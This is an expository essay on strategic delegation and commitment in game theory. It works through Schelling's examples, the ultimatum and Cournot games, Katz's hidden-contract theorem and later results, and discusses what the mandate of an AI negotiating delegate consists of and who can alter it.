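# When Delegation Commits: Hidden Mandates, Secret Renegotiation and AI Delegates

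## How delegation can commit, and three ways it can fail

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone else partly to change how an opponent behaves. Firms let managers set prices, litigants send lawyers to settle, and athletes send agents to negotiate salaries. Much of this delegation has ordinary explanations, such as skill, time or a distaste for haggling. Game theorists have studied a less obvious explanation, which is that a delegate may be willing to do something that the person who appointed her would refuse to do when the time came, and an opponent who knows this has to plan around it.

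The *principal* is the party that hands over the decision, and the *delegate* is the person or AI system that makes it. The *rival* is the other side in the game or bargain, whose behaviour the principal wants to change. The *mandate* is whatever fixes how the delegate will act: an incentive contract, an instruction or, for an AI system, its prompt, weights and code. The *commitment value* of delegating is how much better the principal does with the delegate than by playing the game itself. A principal could in theory show a rival an AI delegate's prompt or program, whereas nobody can inspect the mind of a human delegate such as a lawyer.

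### Schelling on binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Two parties who are haggling usually have a range of deals that both prefer to no deal. If one insists on a particular deal in that range, the other has little reason to give in, because it knows the first would take less rather than walk away. Schelling argued that a party can get its way by visibly and irreversibly giving up its freedom to accept less.

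His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher won't convince the seller. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who can see the bet must take $16,000 or keep the house. Using an agent can have the same effect. If a board of directors has authorised her to pay at most $16,000, the board cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this, then the seller faces the same choice.

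Such an agent commits the principal because her instructions are hard to change. Schelling also described agents who commit the principal through their own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than the motorist it insures, because it has a reputation to maintain for future accidents.

Schelling (1980) returned to delegation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with some rougher cases. A firm that passes its unpaid bills to a collection agency is no longer there to hear the debtors' pleas. A government can make a reprisal believable, even one it might shrink from itself, by conspicuously giving authority to a commander whose motives are known. Schelling also gave a numerical example, a small two-player game in which the player who moves last earns only 1 because the rival can foresee his sensible reply and exploit it. If he irrevocably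 assigns the last move to a third person who gains from replying differently, the rival changes course and the player's payoff rises to 5, of which he keeps 3 after paying the third person 2.

### The ultimatum game with and without a delegate

Koçkesen and Ok (2002) work through a simple game in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. Player 1 makes either a low offer, which gives $5 to player 1 and $1 to player 2, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. Player 2 can accept the offer or reject it, in which case both get nothing.

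Suppose first that player 2 plays in person. If player 1 makes a low offer, player 2 gets $1 by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so player 2 accepts. Player 1 foresees this and makes the low offer.

Player 2 would like to threaten to reject low offers. Two definitions help show what is wrong with this threat. A *best response* is the action that pays a player most, given what it expects the other side to do, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has two Nash equilibrium outcomes. In one, player 1 offers low and player 2 accepts. In the other, player 2's strategy is to reject low offers and accept high ones, and player 1, expecting that, offers high. Neither can gain by deviating alone, because a low offer would now earn player 1 nothing instead of $1, and player 2 already gets $5. The threat costs player 2 nothing because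 player 1 never makes a low offer.

A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium that contains no threat a player would be unwilling to carry out. Each strategy has to be a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Player 2's threat fails here, since anyone who actually has a low offer in front of them loses $1 by rejecting it. Only the low offer survives. (The dollar figures have to stand for everything the players care about. Schelling made a similar reservation about the house: an enraged seller might hold on to it out of sheer spite.)

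Player 2 can now hire a delegate in public. Koçkesen and Ok allow two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate a fee only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. The weak contract pays the same fee for accepting either offer.

| Offer and reply | Player 1 | Player 2, before paying for a delegate | Delegate under the tough contract | Delegate under the weak contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
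| Low, accept | $5 | $1 | nothing | fee |
| Low, reject | nothing | nothing | fee | nothing |
| High, accept | $1 | $5 | fee | fee |
| High, reject | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Under the tough contract, the delegate earns her fee only by rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, so that is how she responds. Player 2's own threat to reject a low offer was empty, but the delegate's is credible because she prefers to carry it out. Player 1 has read the contract and knows that a low offer will earn him nothing and a high one $1, so he offers high. This is now the only subgame-perfect outcome.

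Player 2 receives $5 and pays the delegate's fee, which has to match what the delegate could earn elsewhere, plus the cost of hiring her. Playing in person would have brought player 2 $1, so delegation is worthwhile only if the fee and the hiring cost total less than $4. For example, with a fee of $1 and a hiring cost of 50 cents, player 2 ends up with $3.50. The commitment value is then $2.50, the gain over playing in person.

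All the gain comes from the terms of the contract. A delegate under the weak contract would take a low offer just as player 2 would, and player 2 would lose the fee and the hiring cost. Player 1 has no use for a delegate because he already gets $5 without one, which is the most he can get in the game. That holds only when just one side can delegate. Koçkesen and Ok note that if both can, there is an equilibrium in which each side randomises between hiring a delegate and playing in person.

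### How much visible contracts can achieve

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) gives the strongest result for visible contracts. In its delegation game, the players can send delegates to play for them, and the contracts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The paper shows that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can then become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The paper demonstrates the result on a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms each decide how much to produce.

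This result concerns what suitable contracts could bring about and leaves open which party does better. In the ultimatum game, both accepted offers are Pareto-optimal because moving from either one to the other leaves one player $4 worse off. Commitment on both sides can also prevent a deal. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, each able to sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If their offers are incompatible, there is no sale, even though both would have preferred a sale.

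But visible delegates can also help both sides. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual aggression. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. The example assumes that the lawyers know each other's types, and the arrangement depends on this. If fees are negligible, hiring a flexible lawyer is the best choice whatever the other spouse does, and the two lawyers cooperate. A spouse who sends a tough lawyer gains nothing, because the other side's flexible lawyer responds aggressively.

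### The mandate of an AI delegate

Some evidence suggests that software can bind the people who use it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers behavioural experiments on delegation, concludes that handing a game to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment, because participants can no longer change course midway in an emotional reaction to others' moves. This finding concerns the principal's own conduct. Whether the rival can rely on the delegate depends on what the mandate consists of and who can alter it, and both are more complicated for an AI system than for a lawyer with a contract.

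The bottom layer is the model's *weights*, the numbers that a developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds to any given text. Only the developer can change them, unless it has released them for others to download and retrain. Developers also publish documents describing the behaviour they are aiming for. Anthropic, for instance, uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training its Claude models, though it acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. A rival who reads such a document therefore learns what the developer intended but can't be sure the delegate will behave that way.

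The *system prompt* is text that the model receives before each conversation starts. It is the nearest thing to a delegate's written instructions, and a rule such as "reject any offer below $5" would naturally go there. The company that runs the product writes it and can rewrite it. According to an article in Lawfare, these prompts may change rapidly, and Anthropic has chosen to share its own while other labs keep theirs private. Users add further instructions during the conversation.

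When instructions conflict, some outrank others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on its models can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. The *Model Spec* (2025) itself directs the model to obey users and those businesses except in certain categories, such as some harmful requests. So a principal's instruction to an AI delegate holds only where no higher-ranking rule conflicts with it, and the principal doesn't write those rules.

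Engineers call the ordinary code around a model the *harness*. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines it as the infrastructure that mediates between the model's output and what happens in the outside world. It gives the model context, carries out its tool requests, stores its memory and stops it when an action needs approval. Whoever builds or operates the agent can edit this code. It may be the best place to put a firm commitment, because a few lines could block any acceptance below $5 whatever the model writes. Other parts of the harness are less firm. Liu points out that agents often keep files of skills and project notes, and that changes to those files shape later behaviour. When an outside company hosts the whole system, even the institution using it may struggle to inspect or modify it.

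*Tool permissions* determine which actions the delegate can take, such as sending a message or making a payment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that users of its Claude apps can set each action to always allow, needs approval or block. These settings matter a good deal for commitment. If a negotiating agent needs its principal's approval before it can accept or reject an offer, the principal still makes the final decision and is back in player 2's position, facing a low offer and knowing they would lose $1 by rejecting it.

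Because an AI delegate's mandate has these parts, more people can change it than can change a lawyer's contract. Even if the principal leaves its instructions unchanged, the developer can still change the weights or the rules that outrank those instructions.

### Where the commitment breaks

In the ultimatum game with a visible contract, player 1 reads the mandate, the mandate does not change, and the delegate follows it. If any of these conditions fails, player 1 may have no reason to make a high offer.

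If the rival, player 1, cannot see the mandate, he may keep making low offers. He knows that player 2 has hired a delegate, but he cannot rule out that the delegate holds the weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok consider this the normal case, since outsiders cannot observe the contracts in most real transactions. A 1991 theorem by the economist Michael Katz implies that such a hidden contract does not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. Schelling had already said that a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it.

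Showing the mandate does not commit the principal if the principal can secretly change it afterwards. Once a low offer has been made, rejecting it gives up $1 that player 2 and the delegate could share by secretly cancelling the tough contract. Koçkesen and Ok assume that no one renegotiates after the game begins. With an AI delegate, the principal may be able to change the mandate without the delegate's agreement by editing the prompt.

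The remaining danger is that the rival will influence the third party or the delegate. In Schelling's house example, the seller could find the third party to the bet and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from it. Schelling concluded that most contractual commitments only shift the negotiation to somebody else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to give in. He thought troops facing a riot should behave as if no messages were reaching them. A language model that negotiates, however, has to read the rival's messages, which exposes it to persuasion and to *prompt injection*, text from an outside party that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction.

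## The theory of hidden contracts

Katz pointed out in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that most players in economically important games are agents rather than principals. Their employers could therefore try to influence other players through the way they pay these agents. Katz asked whether this can work with a *hidden contract*, one that the rival cannot read, and concluded that under two conditions such a contract cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes.

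### Katz's theorem

Most models of delegation share an order of moves. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, set it out for two principals with one delegate each:

1. Each principal offers its delegate a contract, which she can accept or refuse.
2. The contracts become public.
3. The delegates choose their actions.
4. Everyone sees the actions, and the principals pay what the contracts require.

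With hidden contracts, step 2 no longer applies. Each side still knows the rules of the game and what every outcome is worth to everyone. It also knows that it faces a delegate, because Katz's principals always use one, but it has to guess what the delegate's contract rewards.

In *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (2008), Gerratana and Koçkesen restate the theorem that this game has exactly the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the one the principals would play in person. Koçkesen and Ok note that if the game without delegates has only one Nash equilibrium, hidden delegation can't change the predicted outcome.

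Katz's result holds when it is common knowledge that some contract "solves" the standard agency problems, and when the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The standard problems are that an agent may slack off when nobody is watching and may dislike pay that varies with luck. One contract that can deal with slacking has the agent pay the principal a fixed sum in advance and keep whatever the game then earns, which gives her an owner's reasons to work hard and choose well. If she also shares the principal's preferences, she will play as the principal would have played.

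### Two firms deciding how much to produce

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai used a Cournot duopoly to show the power of visible contracts. The same kind of market is also useful for showing what happens when the contracts are hidden. The figures in this example are the author's own calculations.

Firms A and B sell the same product and choose their outputs at the same time. The price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If A makes *q* and B makes *r*, A's profit is *q* × (12 − *q* − *r*). For a given *r*, this profit is zero when *q* is 0 or 12 − *r* and peaks halfway between, so A's best response is (12 − *r*)/2. Similarly, B's best response is (12 − *q*)/2. Both firms are best responding only when each makes 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

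Now suppose A's owner hires a delegate under a mandate to make 6, and B can read it. B cannot change A's output, so it makes (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The price is 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. The mandate has a commitment value of 2 before the delegate's fee.

If the owner writes the same mandate but B cannot see it, B keeps making 4. Total output is 10, the price falls to 2, and A earns 12, which is less than it would have earned if the owner had left the delegate at 4.

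| A's mandate | B's output if it sees the mandate | A's profit if B sees the mandate | A's profit if B cannot see it and makes 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 7 |

B has no good reason to cut its output to 3 on the suspicion that A has a mandate of 6. If B did make 3, A's best response would be 4.5, which earns A 20.25 rather than 18, and A's owner could write 4.5 into the contract without B finding out. B can work this out too, so it would expect 4.5 and make 3.75, and A would then want 4.125. If the two firms keep reasoning like this, their outputs converge on 4 each.

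So telling B about the mandate doesn't help A's owner if B can't check it. B should assume that the delegate has orders to produce whatever quantity is best for A given B's own output. A mandate of 6 is useful only for its effect on B, and a hidden mandate has no such effect.

### Why the result is general

The example relies on a feature of hidden contracts that Polo and Tedeschi describe for a principal who changes a contract in secret. The other side cannot see the change, so it cannot react to it. The principal therefore compares contracts while holding the other side's action fixed. With visible contracts, the principal would have to work out how that action would change. Polo and Tedeschi think a principal writing a private contract faces a very similar problem.

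From here the argument takes a few steps:

1. Take any equilibrium of the game between delegates. The rival has chosen some action, based on the mandate it expects.
2. If the principal signs a different contract, the rival does not notice, so its action stays the same.
3. The principal therefore signs a contract that leads the delegate to play the principal's best response to that action. This step needs a contract that solves the ordinary agency problems. It also needs the shared preferences, since otherwise the action that is best to get from a delegate might differ from the one the principal would have taken in person.
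4. The rival knows that such a contract exists, expects the delegate to play that best response, and plays its own best response to it.
5. Each action is now a best response to the other, so the pair was already a Nash equilibrium of the game without delegates.

This shows that hidden contracts create no new outcomes. They also remove none. Any Nash equilibrium of the original game can be reproduced if each principal gives its delegate a contract under which she plays the principal's equilibrium strategy. No principal can then gain by secretly switching contracts, because its delegate is already playing a best response.

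Common knowledge matters in step 4. If B thought that firms like A could motivate their managers only with large sales bonuses, B would expect an aggressive manager and might produce less. Katz thought that his conditions typically fail, and that contract terms meant only to deal with incentives and risk may then also commit the delegate.

Polo and Tedeschi show that when contracts are visible, each principal acts as a Stackelberg leader, a firm that commits to its output first and lets its competitor adjust. In the example, A's owner can consider all of B's possible replies and pick the point it likes best, which is 6 against 3. If the contract is hidden, A's owner faces only the one output B has already decided on.

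That extra power does not always make principals richer. Polo and Tedeschi discuss a well-known model in which both owners visibly pay their managers according to revenues and costs. Each firm then produces 2(*a* − *c*)/5*b*, where *a* is the price at which nobody would buy, *c* is the cost of making one unit and *b* is how fast the price falls as output rises. Suppose that *a* exceeds *c* by 12 and that *b* is 1, which gives the same profits as in the example. The unit cost must be above zero, or paying for revenue would be the same as paying for profit. By this report's calculation, each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither had delegated. Each owner pushes its manager to expand to make the other firm shrink, and both end up worse off. If neither owner could see the other's contract, each firm would make 4 units and earn 16, as it would without delegation.

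Polo and Tedeschi prove that with a richer set of visible contracts, every individually rational outcome can be an equilibrium. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each principal at least as much as it could secure regardless of what the other side does. In the example, one such outcome has each firm producing 3 and earning 18, the most the two can earn if they share the market equally. Hidden contracts rule out this outcome too, because either owner would secretly raise its output to 4.5.

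### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In the quantity game, both firms move at once, so neither can threaten to respond to the other's choice. When one player moves after seeing the other's choice, Nash equilibrium allows empty threats that subgame perfection rules out, such as player 2's threat to reject a low offer in the ultimatum game. Since Katz's theorem is about Nash outcomes, it leaves open whether hidden delegation could make one of these threats believable.

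Gerratana and Koçkesen use a small game to show the gap. Player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 sees this choice before making the same kind of choice. If their choices differ, both get nothing. If both choose left, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose right, the payoffs are reversed.

When player 2 plays in person, they will match player 1's choice, because a payoff of 1 is better than nothing. Player 1 therefore chooses left, and this is the only subgame-perfect outcome. In another Nash equilibrium, player 2 plans to choose right whatever happens, and player 1, expecting this, also chooses right. This equilibrium rests on an empty threat, as in the ultimatum game.

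Both outcomes are Nash outcomes without delegates, and by Katz's theorem both remain so with them. But the theorem is not much help to a player 2 who wants to know whether a stubborn delegate with a hidden contract could get him 2 instead of 1. Gerratana and Koçkesen argue that for games played in sequence it is more appropriate to compare the equilibria with and without delegates that satisfy some form of *sequential rationality*. Roughly, this means that each player makes its best choice at every point in the game, given its beliefs at that point. Gerratana and Koçkesen report that, on this comparison, hidden contracts that nobody can renegotiate allow the right-hand outcome as well as the left-hand one. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen, 2007) extends this kind of result to games in which both players can sign hidden contracts.

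Secrecy does much more damage in the quantity game because a delegate with a mandate to make 6 really does make 6, and the owner loses profit if B hasn't backed down. In the left-right game, a stubborn delegate lowers player 2's payoff only if player 1 chooses left. If player 1 expects stubbornness and chooses right, player 2 gains nothing by secretly swapping the stubborn contract for a flexible one, since both lead to the same outcome. Gerratana and Koçkesen generalize this point. When hidden contracts do change the outcome, any move by the delegate that would be irrational for the principal must come at a point that equilibrium play never reaches. Otherwise the principal and delegate could agree on a sensible move and share the gain.

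The theorem therefore most undermines mandates that the delegate must actually carry out to the principal's detriment. It counts much less against threats, but a hidden contract does not guarantee that a threat will work, because the left-hand outcome remains an equilibrium and the theorem does not determine which of the two the players will reach.

### Principals with no choice but to delegate

Koçkesen and Ok point out that the principal in Katz's model has to delegate. This seems a fair description of a large company, which can't operate without managers. It fits less well with a litigant who could have argued her own case or an athlete who could have negotiated his own salary.

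The difference matters because the rival may learn something from the decision to hire. Suppose A's owner could run the firm in person but instead pays a delegate a fee of 1 under a hidden contract. If B goes on making 4, the owner does best by having the delegate make 4 as well, which leaves A with 15 rather than 16. B might reasonably wonder why the owner spent the money. In Katz's model every principal delegates, so a rival learns nothing about the contract from seeing a delegate.

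The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases in which the rival knows that the principal delegated but not on what terms. In *Unobserved Delegation*, Fershtman and Kalai (1997) describe situations in which hidden delegation is beneficial even though the players could have played for themselves, and Koçkesen and Ok argue that this can happen in a large class of sequential games.

### How economists received the result

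Doubts about visible contracts were in print before Katz's paper. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* (Coughlan and Wernerfelt, 1989) examined models in which manufacturers sell through independent distributors partly for strategic reasons, and raised two objections. One was that, under consistent assumptions about markets and contracts, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium has infinitely many levels of delegation in every distribution channel, which real markets obviously do not have.

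Coughlan and Wernerfelt also objected that the models implicitly assume competitors can see every agreement within a channel. Without this assumption, the strategic effects disappear unless firms can credibly guarantee that they have no secret side agreements, and Coughlan and Wernerfelt thought such guarantees "virtually impossible" to maintain. They concluded that distributors must exist for other reasons, and expected a study of real channels that controlled for visibility to reject the strategic explanation.

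Katz's theorem broadened the criticism. By the time Koçkesen and Ok wrote, economists had applied strategic delegation to competition between firms, international trade, bargaining and monetary policy, and almost all of this work assumed that outsiders could observe the contracts. Since outsiders cannot do so in most real transactions, Koçkesen and Ok thought that Katz's findings called the work's empirical relevance "into serious question". Polo and Tedeschi report a similar complaint, that the main results depend on contracts being both public and impossible to renegotiate. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) wrote in *Strategic Delegation* that the assumption of visible contracts had drawn "harsh criticism". They accepted that the intuition behind it may be convincing but said that the formal analysis was not obvious.

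The charge seems strongest against models of managers' pay in markets like the one with firms A and B. Such games have a single Nash equilibrium, both sides move at once, and the whole strategic effect depends on a competitor reading a pay contract. The charge is weaker against bargaining models, where much of the benefit comes from threats. How often contracts are hidden is an empirical question, and the answer must vary by setting. Many listed companies, for example, must disclose how they pay their top executives. But disclosure does not answer Coughlan and Wernerfelt's objection, because a competitor who reads the contract still can't be sure that the company and the executive have no other agreement.

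Some later work assumes from the start that contracts are hidden. Kim and Baik study contests in which two players each hire a delegate to compete for a prize, and neither side learns the other's contract before the delegates choose their effort. They compare this case with one in which contracts are visible and find, among other things, that hiding the contracts narrows the gap between what the two delegates stand to earn in performance-related pay. Other work looks for conditions under which a hidden contract still commits. In *Credible Delegation*, Corts and Neher (2003) conclude that when firms delegate decisions to other firms, hidden contracts commit if and only if they delegate to several firms with separate owners.

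## When theory gives hidden delegation a strategic effect

Economists have found several ways for a hidden contract to matter in models that drop one of the restrictions on Katz's theorem. In some of them, the rival has the demanding task of inferring from other clues what the contract probably contains.

### Terms written for other reasons

Katz himself acknowledged that terms meant only to deal with the delegate's effort or dislike of risk may also commit her. The rival need not see those terms if it knows the principal's problem and can work out how the principal would handle it.

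Baik and Kim (2014), in *Contests with Bilateral Delegation*, provide a model in which this effect can be calculated. Two players each hire a delegate, under a hidden contract, to compete for a prize. Each delegate bears the cost of her own effort, and her chance of winning equals her share of the total effort. Nobody can verify effort in court, so a player can pay only for a win. When both players value the prize equally, each promises its delegate a third of the prize for winning, and each delegate spends a twelfth of the prize's value on effort.

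Suppose the prize is worth $120. Each delegate gets $40 if she wins, spends $10 and wins half the time, so she expects to make $10. Each player expects half of the remaining $80, which is $40. If the players fought in person under the same rule for winning, each would spend $30 and expect to make $30. Both players do better with delegates because the delegates spend less on fighting.

Neither player gains by secretly offering its delegate more. If one player raised its delegate's share to half the prize, the delegate's effort would rise to about $14.50 and her chance of winning to 59%, but the player would keep only $60 of each win and expect about $35.50. The delegates' restraint is believable because motivating them is expensive. If a delegate could buy the claim to the prize for a fixed sum, she would spend $30, just as the player would, and the effect would disappear, as Katz's theorem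 implies.

This depends on the players being unable to do the work themselves. Against a delegate who spends $10, a player who secretly took over would spend about $24.60 and expect a net gain of about $60.70. Baik and Kim assume that both players delegate, which fits litigants who need a lawyer.

### Seeing the delegate but not the contract

Koçkesen and Ok change a different assumption. In their ultimatum game, player 2 can play in person or hire a delegate. Player 1 can see whether player 2 has hired a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has. The tough contract rewards her for rejecting low offers, and the weak one rewards her for accepting anything.

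With a fee of $1 and a hiring cost of 50 cents, player 2 ends up with these amounts:

| Player 2's choice | If player 1 offers low | If player 1 offers high |
|---|---|---|
| Play in person | $1 | $5 |
| Hire under the tough contract | −$1.50 | $3.50 |
| Hire under the weak contract | −$0.50 | $3.50 |

When player 1 meets player 2 in person, he still offers low. When he meets a delegate, a high offer earns him $1 under either contract, while a low offer earns $5 if her contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. If he thinks the contract is weak with probability *w*, a low offer earns him $5*w* on average, so he prefers the low offer if *w* is above 1/5 and the high offer if it is below.

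The game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, player 2 expects that player 1 would often make a low offer even to a delegate, so player 2 hires no one, receives a low offer and accepts $1. If player 1 made a delegate a low offer with probability *q*, hiring a weak delegate would bring player 2 an average of 3.50 − 4*q* dollars, which is no better than $1 when *q* is at least 5/8. More generally, *q* must be at least 1 minus a quarter of the combined fee and hiring cost. For player 1 to be willing to make those low offers, he must believe that an unexpected delegate has the weak contract with probability at least 1/5.

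In the other kind of equilibrium, player 2 hires a delegate and chooses the tough contract with probability at least 4/5. Player 1 offers high and player 2 keeps $3.50, as much as under a visible contract. Player 1 never offers low in an equilibrium where player 2 hires a delegate. If player 1 sometimes did, the weak contract would pay player 2 more than the tough one, so player 2 would always choose it. Player 1 would then always offer low, and player 2 would lose 50 cents instead of earning $1 by playing in person.

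Koçkesen and Ok generalise this to finite games in which two players take turns and see each other's moves. If delegation is cheap enough, the principal can obtain any Nash equilibrium payoff at least as good as its subgame-perfect payoff, before subtracting the cost of delegation, provided the rival's strategy contains no empty threats. The principal can therefore use a delegate with a hidden contract to make threats that would be empty if it made them itself.

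They apply the result to a market in which one firm sets its output first. The leader has no reason to delegate, but the follower generally does. In the previous section's market, where the price is 12 minus total output, firm A would lead by making 6 units without delegation, and B would respond with 3 and earn 9. Now suppose A believes B's delegate will flood the market if A makes more than 2 units. A then makes 2, B's delegate makes 5, and B earns 25 before paying the delegate. B has no reason to change the contract secretly, since 5 is its best response to 2 and the delegate never has to flood the market.

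The result does not extend to models of managers' pay in which both firms choose output at the same time. It also holds only if nobody can renegotiate the contract, as Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) note in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*. But a cost of renegotiating can be enough to keep the threat credible. Rejecting a low offer gives up $1, so player 2 and the delegate have no reason to rewrite the contract if doing so costs $1 or more. Koçkesen and Ok note that delegation therefore survives in the example if renegotiating costs as much as the original hiring, provided that this cost is at least $1 and delegation is still worth paying for.

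### Why pay for a delegate who changes nothing?

Whether hidden delegation works depends on what player 1 would think on meeting a delegate. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should usually suspect a tough contract. Their argument is a form of *forward induction*, which means treating an opponent's earlier choice as evidence of the opponent's plans.

In a standard example credited to Elon Kohlberg, a player can take a safe $2 or enter a game with someone else. In that game, each chooses one of two meeting places without knowing the other's choice. Meeting at the first place pays her $3 and the other person $1, and meeting at the second reverses these amounts. If they choose different places, both get nothing. If she turns down the $2, the other person should expect her at the first place, because going to the second could earn her at most $1.

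In the ultimatum game, player 2 gives up a safe $1 to hire a delegate. With a weak contract and a low offer, player 2 would lose 50 cents. Player 1 might therefore conclude that the delegate is tough and make a high offer. If player 2 expects this, hiring is worthwhile, and the outcome without delegation is no longer an equilibrium.

This is less clear-cut than the meeting example. A weak delegate also earns player 2 $3.50 if player 1 offers high, so player 2 might hire one and hope that player 1 assumes the delegate is tough. Koçkesen and Ok discuss the formal difficulties this causes. Eric van Damme's forward-induction test rules out the equilibria without delegation if player 2 must choose one contract for certain. It fails if player 2 can randomise, because it requires a single continuation that makes the deviation profitable, and any mixture that is at least 4/5 tough leads to a high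 offer. A stronger test by Nabil Al-Najjar drops this requirement and rules out those equilibria, but in some other games it also eliminates equilibria that seem reasonable.

Koçkesen and Ok use their own refinement, *well-supported equilibrium*. Suppose player 1 expects to face player 2 but meets a delegate instead. His beliefs and response must then match those in some equilibrium in which player 2 hires a delegate, if one exists. Player 1 makes a high offer in every such equilibrium, so he must also make one to the unexpected delegate. Hiring her is then profitable for player 2, so no equilibrium in which player 2 plays in person is well-supported.

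The paper proves a more general version. If the game has a Nash equilibrium that gives the principal a higher payoff than the subgame-perfect one, and the rival's strategy in it again contains no empty threats, then the principal hires a delegate in every well-supported equilibrium when delegation costs little enough. If the game has no such Nash equilibrium, the principal never hires a delegate.

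Under the refinement, player 1 supposes that he was wrong about which equilibrium they were playing. He could equally well suppose that player 2 had made a mistake. Koçkesen and Ok find a mistake less likely because hiring someone takes time and money, and people seldom do it without thinking. Their argument seems reasonable for a litigant choosing a lawyer, but it is a claim about psychology that the mathematics can't settle.

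There is also a reasonable argument for the opposite conclusion. If player 1 cannot see the contract, the weak contract is never worse for player 2 than the tough one, and it is $1 better after a low offer. If player 1 rules out the tough contract for this reason, he will make a low offer to any delegate, so player 2 should not hire one. This argument applies a test that repeatedly removes strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that their delegation equilibria fail this test, but reply that the equilibria pass if there is even a small chance that player 1 will see the contract.

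Some experimental evidence also counts against the forward-induction argument. Fershtman and Gneezy found that responders in an ultimatum game did worse with unobserved delegates, whom proposers thought more willing to accept tough offers. Koçkesen and Ok point out, however, that the player who delegated in that experiment could not choose to play in person, so using a delegate could not signal anything.

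### Instructions, repetition and the chance of being read

Fershtman and Kalai find that the benefit of unobserved delegation depends on the type of delegation, whether repetition is possible, and how likely the rival is to observe it.

The two types of delegation are incentive delegation, in which the delegate has a pay scheme and chooses her own moves, and instructive delegation, in which she must follow a strategy the principal gives her. An instruction can specify a reply to every possible offer, but the principal needs a way to enforce it, which is difficult for offers that never arrive. Koçkesen and Ok tie the delegate's pay to the game's outcome partly because a principal can observe the outcome but often can't observe her whole strategy, especially if she randomises.

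The ultimatum game suggests why the chance that player 1 reads the contract matters so much. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he reads it before making his offer, and that he offers a high amount when he has not read it. A tough contract then always brings a high offer, while a weak one brings a low offer 1% of the time. This costs player 2 an average of 4 cents, which is enough to make player 2 strictly prefer the tough contract.

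A larger chance that player 1 reads the contract also helps if he is sceptical and offers low whenever he has not read it. Before costs, a weak delegate then always earns $1, while a tough delegate earns $5 if player 1 reads her contract and nothing otherwise. The tough contract is therefore better if he reads it more than one time in five. If he reads it more than half the time, hiring a tough delegate for a total of $1.50 also beats playing in person. This result does not require forward induction.

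Repetition can help because a delegate's past behaviour reveals something about her mandate. Suppose she faces a series of opponents who offer low until they have seen her reject a low offer. The first rejection costs player 2 $1, but each later high offer is worth $4 more than a low one. A principal playing in person could also try to build a reputation for rejecting low offers, so a delegate has an added benefit mainly if later opponents believe that her mandate has not changed since they last saw her reject an offer.

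### When both sides can sign hidden contracts

Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* shows that when both players can sign hidden contracts, these can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game that gives each player more than its individually rational payoff. Delegation can therefore help the two sides cooperate, as well as give one an advantage over the other.

A threat can help both sides. Suppose an investor can fund a founder's business or decline, and declining leaves them with 2 each. If she funds it, the founder can share the profits, which gives them 3 each, or take most of the money. If he takes the money, she can settle, which leaves her with 1 and him with 4, or start a lawsuit that leaves both with nothing.

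If the investor handles the dispute herself, she will settle. The founder knows this and would take the money, so the investor declines to fund the business, and each gets 2. But if the founder believes the investor's lawyer will sue, he shares, and each gets 3 before the lawyer's fee. The lawsuit never happens, so the investor gains nothing by secretly giving the lawyer a softer contract.

Koçkesen's theorem allows many outcomes and doesn't determine which will occur. Koçkesen and Ok report that well-supportedness also gives a weaker result when both sides can delegate, namely that at least one of them will. This result holds only in games where a principal could gain by committing to a threat and no equilibrium has a principal randomising over whether to delegate.

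Koçkesen's result, like the one-sided one, depends on contracts that nobody can renegotiate. The founder has no reason to fear the lawyer if he expects her and the investor to agree to settle as soon as he takes the money.

### Several delegates with different owners

The commitment that Corts and Neher found with several separately owned agent firms holds even when the parties can renegotiate. Each agent firm knows that the principal might change another firm's contract, and this limits the terms it will accept.

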